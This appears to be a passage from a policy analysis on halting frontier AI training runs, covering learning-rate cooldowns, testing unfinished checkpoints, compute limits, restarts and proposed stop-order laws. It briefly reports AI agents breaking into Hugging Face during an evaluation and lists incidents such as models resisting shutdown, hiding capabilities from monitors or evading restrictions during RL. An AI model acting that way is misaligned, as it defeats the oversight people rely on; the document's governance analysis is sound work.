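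*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model planned a cosine schedule over 5.93 trillion tokens but cut it off at 5.5 trillion, or 93%. By then the learning rate was $6.2 \times 10^{-5}$, close to its planned minimum of $6 \times 10^{-5}$, so the run missed little of the noise reduction that comes from lowering it. According to the loss formula, the missing tokens would have lowered the loss by 0.001 to 0.002. After mid-training and a context extension, the base model scored 80.6 on GSM8K, against 81.1 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. No version was trained on all 5.93 trillion tokens for comparison, but the model was clearly competitive despite the early stop.

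A WSD run, by contrast, may not have started its cooldown at 90%. Liu and colleagues began the last pretraining cooldown of LLM-jp-4 at about 96% of the tokens, so stopping at 90% would have missed the jump in scores that came with it. Averaging recent checkpoints would probably have recovered much of that gain.

The estimate also depends on what the 90% refers to. The ZGCM developers followed pretraining with 600 billion tokens of mid-training on denser material, including worked reasoning, instructions and recordings of agents. They gave successive checkpoints a short fine-tuning before testing them. Between the start and end of mid-training, scores rose from 36% to 74% on the competition problems of MATH-500 and from 30% to 73% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The last checkpoint had three passes of fine-tuning instead of two, which may have contributed to the gains but probably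 doesn't explain most of an increase this large.

Across both stages, 90% of ZGCM-1's tokens is 4.31 trillion. A run stopped there would be only a fifth of the way through mid-training, so the model could miss much of the improvement from that stage. It would also miss any later gains from RL. An order to stop a run at "90%" could therefore leave a nearly finished base model if the percentage covers pretraining alone, or a model that has barely started learning to reason and follow instructions if it covers every stage.

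## Whether an inspector can measure an unfinished model

The three views also differ on whether testing a halted model's last checkpoint shows what the model can do. If the developer used an anytime schedule and kept an average of the weights, an inspector can test that average directly. If the run stopped in the constant-rate phase of a WSD schedule, a direct test underestimates the model, because a short cooldown would improve it. If many skills appear only after post-training, even a cooled base model will fail tests that it could soon pass.

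### How much a raw checkpoint understates

Developers have this problem too. According to Song and colleagues, a key limitation of WSD is that developers can't easily tell how good their current model is until they start a cooldown.

*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers models that learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training (a cooldown) improved their loss by 2.45%, and this percentage barely changed across the settings tested.

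If the same percentage applied to Chinchilla, the raw loss would be about 0.05 too high. Stopping Chinchilla halfway raises its final loss by only 0.022 to 0.035. So an inspector who compared the raw loss with the losses of finished models would mistake a run that had seen all 1.4 trillion tokens for one that had seen 25% to 40% of them (calculated from the two fits of the loss formula).

Schedule-Free runs mostly avoid the problem if the inspector tests the right weights, which are normally the slow weights $x$. But when Song and colleagues set $\beta$ badly, the loss was lower at $y$, the point where the software computes gradients, than at $x$. A running average of $y$ did better than $y$ at every setting they tried, so an inspector who doubts the settings could test that average as well.

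### Predicting the loss from the schedule

An inspector might be able to estimate the effect of a cooldown without running one. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula for the loss at any step $s$ of a run:

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

$$S_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\eta_i, \qquad S_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\sum_{k=1}^{i}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,\lambda^{i-k}$$

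$S_1$ is the sum of the learning rates so far and represents training progress. $S_2$ grows when the learning rate falls. With $\lambda = 0.999$, the value used in the paper, the benefit of each reduction arrives gradually over the next few thousand steps. The other constants come from fitting the formula to real runs.

They fitted it to two 20,000-step runs of a 594-million-parameter model, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. They then predicted the whole loss curve of 60,000-step runs under several other schedules, with a mean error as low as about 0.2%.

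Their fitted values give a predicted loss of 2.737 after 60,000 steps at the peak learning rate. A linear cooldown to zero over another 6,000 steps lowers it to 2.666, a drop of 2.6%, which is close to the figure for diffusion models. Only 0.003 of the 0.071 drop comes from the progress term, and the rest comes from the falling learning rate. Without a cooldown, the run would need about 410,000 steps to reach the same loss, although this estimate extrapolates far beyond the runs used for the fit.

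Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) improved on this in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*. They found that the benefit of a lower rate grows quickly at first, then slowly for a long time, so they replaced the exponential fading in $S_2$ with a power law. For each model size, they fitted the new law to three runs and tested it on schedules not used in the fit, including WSD. At 400 million parameters, the largest size, the mean absolute error was 0.0053, compared with 0.0071 for the earlier law. Both errors are small relative to the effect of a cooldown.

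These laws would be harder to use on a halted frontier run. If the learning rate has been constant, $S_2$ is zero at every step and the training log contains no information about $C$. The inspector would need a branch that the developer had already cooled down, or a value of $C$ from smaller models. But $C$ may change with model size. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) fits a similar law to models trained on text and images, and its size exponent implies larger reductions in text loss for larger models. If so, a value from small models would underestimate how much the halted model could improve.

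Both laws also assume that the training data stay the same, but large developers often switch to better data for the cooldown. The laws predict only loss, not whether the model can write a program or break into a computer.

### Reading capability from the loss

OpenAI has suggested a way to connect loss to capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he published the company's own measurements on text held out from its internal code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the main figures:

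| Loss on OpenAI's test set | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model that began to resolve open mathematics problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Further major abilities that OpenAI expects |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a loss that they won't go below until they can understand and monitor their models better. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed using loss alongside other evaluations to set such limits.

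A limit based on loss would have to specify whether developers measure the loss before or after the cooldown, because raw checkpoints understate the model's performance. At a loss of 0.71, a 2.45% reduction is about 0.017, nearly the full width of the range in which OpenAI expects new abilities. A checkpoint from a constant-rate phase could measure 0.71, just above that range, and reach about 0.69 after a cooldown.

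A model's loss would also be a poor guide to which abilities an inspector should look for. Pachocki stresses that nobody could easily have foreseen which abilities would appear at which loss, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its loss, and that developers use different test sets. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. An inspector with access to the weights could make losses comparable by testing every developer's model on the same private text. Accounting for the effect of post-training, which loss does not capture, is harder because it requires testing what the model can do.

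Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for one measure among several. That seems right for halted models, because loss takes little compute to measure and works on a base model that can't yet follow instructions. However, it can't replace tests of dangerous skills.

### A test procedure

The experiments on averaging, cooldowns and fine-tuning suggest a four-step procedure. The resource estimates below assume a run planned for 25 trillion tokens, the length of Nemotron 3 Super's pretraining.

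| Step | Reason | Extra compute, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Average the recent checkpoints | Removes much of the noise without any training | Almost none |
| Cool down a copy | Removes the noise more fully and gives a lower loss | 1% to 5% |
| Fine-tune the copy lightly | Teaches it to follow instructions and use tools | About 0.02% |
| Evaluate it | Shows what it can do | About 0.01% |

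The inspector averages the checkpoints first because this gives a result within hours. For a model with a trillion parameters, averaging requires reading 2 TB per checkpoint and doing a few trillion additions, which is far less computation than the training run. If the order forbids further pretraining, the inspector can fine-tune and test the averaged model directly.

The cooldown should start from the latest sound checkpoint instead of the average, because averaging first gave no lasting benefit in Tian and colleagues' experiments. The cooldown takes by far the most compute of any step. Tissue and colleagues describe cooldowns of 10% to 20% as typical of WSD, but the earlier estimate for long runs was 1% to 5%. At 1% to 5%, the cooldown for a planned 100-day run would take one to five days on the same chips, or 10 to 50 days on a tenth of them. An inspector without access to a large cluster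 might have to settle for the average.

The choice of cooldown data depends on what the inspector wants to know. A cooldown on ordinary pretraining text shows roughly what the model has already learned. Using the developer's planned final mixture, which has more code and mathematics, shows what model the developer could have had within days or weeks, but it also teaches the model new things.

Fine-tuning takes little compute, since a million examples of 2,000 tokens each, used twice, come to 4 billion tokens. Singhal and colleagues found that it can turn a base model into a competent coding agent. Without it, a test of hacking or programming mainly measures whether the model interprets the task as the tester intended.

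The estimate for evaluation assumes 10,000 attempts of a million tokens each. Generating a token takes about a third of the computation of training on one, so evaluation takes even less computation than fine-tuning. The estimate excludes the extra computation needed for long contexts, and a halted base model may not be able to handle a million tokens without some mid-training to extend its context. The inspector should also test several neighbouring checkpoints and score partial progress on long tasks, because single scores are noisy and can hide a skill that is about to appear.

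A model that passes a test for a dangerous skill under this procedure has the skill. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because the developer might get much more out of the same checkpoint with RL, as Bansal and colleagues did with early checkpoints. An inspector can also run some RL, but published figures don't show how much would be enough for a frontier model. The procedure therefore gives a lower bound on what the checkpoint can do, although a much better one than testing the raw checkpoint would give.

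### What developers and regulators ask for during training

Company safety policies typically schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. These evaluations are supposed to draw out the model's full capabilities. For a checkpoint saved while the learning rate is constant, that seems to require at least weight averaging and some fine-tuning.

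OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for systems with High capability, and also during development for those with Critical capability. The requirement during development can work only if OpenAI tests models before they are finished. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity, it extended real-time monitoring to all use of the model with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

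On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of continuing. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration and describes its guidelines as early. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

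The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says that under the guidelines, after a safety analysis, developers should also use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own training environments and find the gaps. They should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block training if this happens too often. But the guidelines cover only RL, so they would not apply to a run stopped during pretraining.

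OpenAI's newer policy, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release. A model halted in pretraining would not normally have reached either review.

Regulation seems to leave a similar gap. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, agree to set trigger points for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, for example at a certain amount of training compute. A company can set these points during pretraining, but the Code doesn't require a cooldown or fine-tuning before the lighter evaluations. The full risk assessment comes before a model goes on the market.

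OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. Its procedures for assessing severe risks apply to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under the EU rules to considering at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, and it must revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities. These requirements account for the fact that capability can change after pretraining, but a developer that never deploys its halted checkpoint would have little to report.

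### Whether the test creates the forbidden model

An inspector who cools down and fine-tunes a halted model could produce the model that the order was meant to prevent. The risk depends on the step. Averaging only combines weights that the developer already has. A cooldown on ordinary text seems to add little new learning, since 96% of the drop in loss in the worked example comes from the falling learning rate. A cooldown on specialised data adds more, and RL can produce skills that the checkpoint showed almost no sign of.

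The usual answer would be to test a copy on hardware that the developer doesn't control and then delete it, leaving the developer with the raw checkpoint it had before. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper on verifying AI agreements describes part of how this could work. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.) Both sides would approve the test code, which would run inside a secure area of a chip. The inspector would check that the weights being tested match those from training, so that nobody could substitute a weaker model.

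A cooldown complicates that check because it changes the weights. The inspector would have to match the raw checkpoint first, then carry out the cooldown under the same supervision. MIRI also warns that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined state, and that evaluators still can't keep up with what frontier models can do.

The test itself can be dangerous even if custody keeps the finished copy away from the developer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, and a test of a halted model would need at least that much isolation.

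An inspector can reduce both risks by testing after each step instead of only at the end. If the averaged model can already carry out a cyberattack after light fine-tuning, the inspector doesn't need to run a learning-rate cooldown or any RL. If it can't, the inspector has to decide whether a more reliable answer is worth making the copy more capable.

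## What it takes to finish or resume a run after an order

An authority that halts a run would usually want to stop the developer from finishing the model later, and most proposals would do this by limiting training compute. The three views differ on whether that is enough once checkpoints exist. If averaging recent weights already gives a good model, the limit comes too late. If the model still needs a cooldown, whether the limit works depends on how much compute the cooldown takes. If the checkpoint is only a starting point for further work, the limit has to cover post-training too.

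### One run halted at 60%

Suppose a developer plans a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP and an order halts it at 60%, after $6 \times 10^{25}$. Assume a constant learning rate and a plan of 25 trillion tokens in batches of 25 million, which comes to a million steps. (All figures for this run are arithmetic.) The time needed for any further work is

$$\text{time in seconds} = \frac{C}{n \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4}$$

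where $C$ is the work in FLOP and $n$ is the number of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The second number is the H100's peak speed as given by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The factor 0.4 assumes that training achieves 40% of the peak.

| Route | Extra FLOP | On 10,000 H100s | On 16 H100s |
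|---|---|---|---|
| Average ten stored checkpoints | about $10^{13}$ | hours, mostly reading files | hours, mostly reading files |
| Cooldown, 1% of the compute spent | $6 \times 10^{23}$ | 2 days | 3 years |
| Cooldown, 5% | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | 9 days | 15 years |
| Cooldown, 10% | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | 18 days | 30 years |
| Cooldown as long as K2's, 12.5% | $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 22 days | 38 years |
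| Cooldown as long as Nemotron 3 Super's, 25% | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 44 days | 75 years |
| Resume to the planned end | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | 117 days | 200 years |

The percentages are shares of the compute already used. NVIDIA's cooldown took 20% of its whole run, or 25% of the compute used before the cooldown. For a developer with 100,000 H100s, even resuming the run and finishing it would take only 12 days.

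The routes that need less compute probably bring most of the improvement in loss. According to the two fits of the loss formula, the missing 10 trillion tokens would lower the loss by 0.005 to 0.011, while the cooldown in the worked example from Tissue and colleagues' formula lowered it by 0.071. That example used a much smaller model, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a developer who resumed the run would get most of the drop in loss from the final cooldown. The formula doesn't account for changes of data, but a developer could also use the better data planned for the last stage in a cooldown.

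Storage rules designed for crash recovery may leave too few suitable checkpoints for averaging. For RL, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving every 50 to 100 steps and keeping only the last three checkpoints. Those would span at most 200 steps, while the averaging experiments used windows of thousands of steps.

### What a compute limit would block

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and post-training above $10^{23}$, and it would require approval and monitoring for anything above $10^{22}$. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft treats all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so the limit for the halted run would be $10^{23}$ FLOP. A 1% cooldown would take six times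 this limit, a 10% cooldown 60 times, and resuming to the end 400 times.

The rule on cluster size makes the FLOP limits easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues say that an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP, but this assumes that the chips run at nearly full speed. At 40% of full speed, the cluster would take 18 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, about six months to reach $10^{23}$, and five years to reach $10^{24}$.

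These times are too short for a model of this size because they don't account for memory limits. The standard estimate, $6ND$, implies that the model in the example has about 670 billion active parameters. Its 16-bit weights alone would need 1,330 GB, slightly more than the 1,280 GB of memory on 16 H100s, and the data needed for training would take up about seven times as much as the weights.

The post-training limit would still allow a short cooldown. In the example, $10^{23}$ FLOP is enough for 1,000 steps, a tenth of the 10,000 that Hägele and colleagues needed to nearly match cosine. A 1,000-step linear cooldown would give about 44% of the benefit of a 6,000-step one, according to Tissue and colleagues' formula. The formula's constants come from small models, so this estimate is rough. The light fine-tuning in the inspector's procedure would also fit within the limit, at $1.6 \times 10^{22}$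 FLOP. Both the cooldown and the fine-tuning would need approval under the draft because they exceed $10^{22}$ FLOP.

A limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP, if enforced, would therefore stop the developer from resuming the run or completing a full cooldown. With approval, the developer could still do a partial cooldown or some fine-tuning. The limit can't prevent averaging, which takes about a billionth of the $10^{22}$ FLOP threshold, or stop anyone from using the checkpoint as it is.

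A higher limit might not block the cooldown either. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives $10^{25}$ FLOP as an example of a ceiling cited in regulatory proposals. A 10% cooldown would fall below such a ceiling if it counted only training after the order. If it counted all the compute used on the model, the checkpoint would already be over the ceiling and any further training would break the rule.

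Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat restricting training, post-training and inference (running a model) as separate capacities an authority may need. They point out that once someone has trained a dangerous system, the authority has to focus on restricting inference. The same would apply if a checkpoint from a halted run already had a dangerous skill.

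### Restarting from the weights alone

An authority might hope to make a restart harder by having the developer delete everything except the weights. The main loss would be the optimizer state. Adam changes each parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where $m$ is the average of recent gradients and $v$ the average of their squares. In a run that is well under way, noisy gradients partly cancel in $m$ but not in $v$, so the ratio is usually well below 1. On the first step after a reset, Adam has only one gradient $g$ to work with. Once it corrects for having started from zero, $m$ equals $g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ equals its absolute value. Every parameter then moves by the full learning rate, in a direction that depends on a single batch. This probably explains much of the instability that *LLMTailor* warns about.

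However, the averages refill quickly. With common settings, $m$ covers about the last 10 steps and $v$ covers the last 20 to 1,000. A developer can keep the learning rate low until the averages refill, as the K2 developers did with their 1,000-step ramp. A ramp of that length is 0.1% of the planned run in the example.

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) has the most useful experiments on restarting from weights alone, with models of up to 10 billion parameters. The largest had trained on 300 billion tokens from one dataset. The researchers raised the learning rate back to its peak and trained the model on 300 billion tokens from a second dataset, with 5% of the old data mixed in. Its final loss averaged 1.89 across both datasets, compared with 1.87 for a model trained from scratch on all the data. In an appendix, the researchers report that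 keeping or dropping the optimizer state led to a similar final loss.

Raising the learning rate again seems to be a bigger problem than losing the optimizer state. When researchers restarted a finished model on the data it had already trained on, the loss rose by 0.1, or by 0.2 with twice the peak rate, and was slow to recover. The loss didn't rise this way when they kept the rate at its low final value. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) had also found that models didn't seem to recover from the rise in loss.

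A run halted in its constant-rate phase should largely avoid the problem, because its learning rate was still at the peak and its loss already includes the noise that a high rate causes. Training can continue much as before after a short ramp, so in this respect an unfinished checkpoint is easier to resume than a finished model.

*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes importing a checkpoint without the optimizer state (Adam's averages) as a common workflow. Better training methods may make warmup unnecessary. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) controls the size of each update relative to the weights. With this method, a 150-million-parameter model stayed stable when training resumed without warmup, though the researchers kept the optimizer state in that test.

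Losing the place in the data matters less for the model's quality. If the developer didn't know which text the model had already seen and drew at random from the whole collection, about 60% of the next tokens would be repeats. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on fresh text, so the repeats should do little harm.

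The data order and the random-number state matter more to an inspector who wants to check the training record, because nobody can repeat a stretch of training exactly without them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes how engineers sometimes go back a few steps after a planned restart and check that the loss repeats bit for bit.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a checkpoint from an RL run also holds a pointer into the store of past attempts and a coefficient that controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. A developer who lost these would probably have to retune the run, but would still have the model.

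Deleting the optimizer state is therefore a weak safeguard against a restart.

### How often large runs restart

Developers have a lot of practice at resuming runs because hardware often fails at this scale. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *MoFa* (2025). *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that hardware caused 78% of them and that Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on productive training.

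Newer figures from Meta show better recovery on larger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions that add up to 678 in a recurring job on about 32,000 chips, yet 95% to 97% of the time went to productive training. The paper estimates a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips. If the whole cluster has to stop for 10 minutes each time, only 44% of the time is productive. The paper proposes splitting the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so the others can keep training while one recovers. This would shorten the stall to 3 minutes and raise the productive share to 80%.

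A sudden halt doesn't have to waste much work either. Wan and colleagues save a checkpoint after every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%, and they report 97% productive time in a three-month run on 9,600 chips. *Leto* (2026) measures a recovery that takes 88 seconds with existing methods, including 53 seconds spent repeating lost work.

Crash recovery is easier than resuming after an order, because the same staff restart the same code on mostly the same machines. After months of suspension, the developer might have different chips, newer software and fewer of the original engineers. But restarting with changed code is common. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 deliberate restarts for code or data changes across all of ByteDance's language-model training jobs in three months. One job on 1,000 chips went through 28 runs in ten days, partly because of such changes.

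Damage to the checkpoint could be harder for a new team to handle. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 of their interruptions to numerical errors or silent data corruption, where a chip returns wrong results without reporting a fault. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Even the original team, with its diagnostic tools, took from several hours to several days to find the causes.

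### Detecting continued training

A limit on further training works only if the authority can tell when someone breaks it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that about five years of serious effort could make this possible. One scheme they describe would install verification hardware in data centres and analyse the records in a separate data centre that both sides have checked, without exposing either side's secrets.

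Barnett and colleagues rate several simpler measures as technologically ready: chip-shipment tracking, data-centre inspections and whistleblower channels. They give their lowest rating to monitoring through software and through mechanisms built into the chips. The ready measures can show who has enough chips for a cooldown, but are less useful for showing what those chips are doing.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, monitoring would start by determining whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. For a halted run, the inspector also has to know which model is being trained, because a cooldown uses the same kind of computation as any other training. The proposal would help by requiring developers to hand over code and data for runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP, and checkpoints on request. The inspector could then check whether an approved run had started from the halted model.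 In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that it is difficult to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why the registration rule now covers memory as well as computing power. It argues that this rule, an initial inventory of chips, whistleblowers and inspections would together make it very unlikely that anyone could hide a frontier-scale training operation. That conclusion doesn't fully apply to finishing a halted run, because a 10% cooldown takes only 6% of the planned run's compute. It therefore needs fewer chips or less time, which gives inspectors less to find.

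An ordinary computer with enough storage can average checkpoints, so chip monitoring would reveal almost nothing about it. Preventing it would require control over the stored checkpoints. Barnett and colleagues rate the security of model weights at medium readiness, meaning it would take significant effort to put into practice.

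## What existing and proposed stop orders say about unfinished models

Most existing and proposed legal powers to stop or restrict AI models seem designed for finished models. Whether such a power works for an unfinished model depends on whether it covers a training run in progress, whether its definitions include partly trained models, who holds the checkpoints after an order, and what ends the order.

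### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access stopped on June 12, the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* that the government relied on the Export Control Reform Act and acted on a claim about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The government used no formal process, and Anthropic complied under threat of criminal penalties.

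The order cut off access to finished models and did not concern training. Anthropic evidently kept the weights, since it had the models running again a day after the restrictions ended. The order is therefore a weak precedent for halting a run. Export controls mainly limit who may receive a technology, and a checkpoint kept in the developer's own data centre has no customers.

### The proposals and their status in December 2026

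MIRI's draft treaty has the most direct rules on training. They appear in Article IV of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in a fuller agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, and both versions set the same compute limits. Under the fuller version, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and the halt would last until superintelligence can be developed safely, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

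Among bills in the US Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) has the most detailed stop power. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build new models, so it is unclear whether the July 2026 wording will survive.

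The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to shut those systems down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, with members of Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could only ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who finds the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, still described the bill on November 5 as an early, private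 draft.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill remained in committee. Sanders repeated his demand for a pause in a Senate speech on December 2 (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Senate negotiators have also been working on a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

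None of these US proposals is law, and any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees bipartisan openings for frontier-model rules, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because the president belongs to the other party.

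California's SB 53 is in force. It requires disclosure and incident reports but gives nobody the power to stop a training run. The governor vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The EU AI Act, which is also law, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 and request measures from their providers under Article 93, including withdrawing a model from the market.

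### Stopping a run in progress

MIRI's proposed treaty covers ongoing training. Under Article IV, a country that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with approval from the ISIA, the oversight agency the treaty would create. The agency could also pause smaller runs, between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour. Such a pause can cover a whole class of runs, so an alarming result from one model could leave several others unfinished.

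Before a run of this smaller size starts, Article IV would also have the agency approve a set of small changes that the developer may make to the training procedure. A developer who feared a pause could propose an early cooldown as one of these changes. The draft doesn't mention cooldowns, so the agency would have to decide whether one counts as a small change.

The FRONTIER Act covers development too, but the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than \$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to provide help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A model in RL could meet this test because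 it already uses tools and attempts tasks. The case would be harder to make against a model in pretraining, which may be weeks away from doing anything by itself.

An order under the bill can apply to only part of a model's development, or only to particular purposes. The Secretary could therefore halt pretraining but allow an inspector to cool down a copy and test it. This flexibility would be useful for unfinished models, although nothing in the bill suggests it was designed with cooldowns in mind.

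The AI Kill Switch Act would apply later, because the Secretary may issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the bill's text. Incidents include resisting a shutdown, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, and pursuing a goal the developer didn't intend. Behavior during red-teaming and other structured tests doesn't count. RL is training, not a test, so an agent that got around its restrictions during an RL run might well cause an incident. Pretraining is much less likely to produce one.

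Press accounts of Anthropic's draft bill suggest that it might leave no federal authority able to halt a training run. They describe the court's power as blocking a model's release or use, and the draft would forbid every other federal department, agency and officer to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. However, the accounts also refer to suspending "a model", which may be meant to include its development.

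The Sanders bill would pause advanced AI development in general, so the government wouldn't need to show that a particular run is dangerous. The EU's strongest measures apply to models on the market, which the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall. A model still in training isn't on the market yet. Article 93 also lets the Commission request risk mitigation after an evaluation raises serious concern, which might affect development but isn't an explicit power to stop a run.

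A developer that pauses before training begins avoids leaving an unfinished model, since there is no new checkpoint to test, store or finish. Phillips reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

### A run halted at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model that "was trained" using more than $10^{26}$ operations. Suppose a developer plans a run of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP but stops at $9 \times 10^{25}$. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover the checkpoint, because its training compute is below the threshold. On that reading, the Secretary couldn't name it in an order.

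The definition of a frontier developer suggests a broader reading, because it includes an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. The words "initiated the training of" make most sense if a model can count as a frontier model during training. Section 8 also lets the Secretary suspend development, which normally comes before a model is finished. A court might therefore decide that the bill covers any run planned to exceed the threshold.

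There are still good arguments for the literal reading. "Development" would still mean something, since a developer can go on training a model with RL after it passes $10^{26}$. An entity could also have "initiated the training" of a model that others finished. Willfully violating an order could bring up to ten years in prison, and US courts tend to resolve serious ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan repeats the two definitions and doesn't settle the question.

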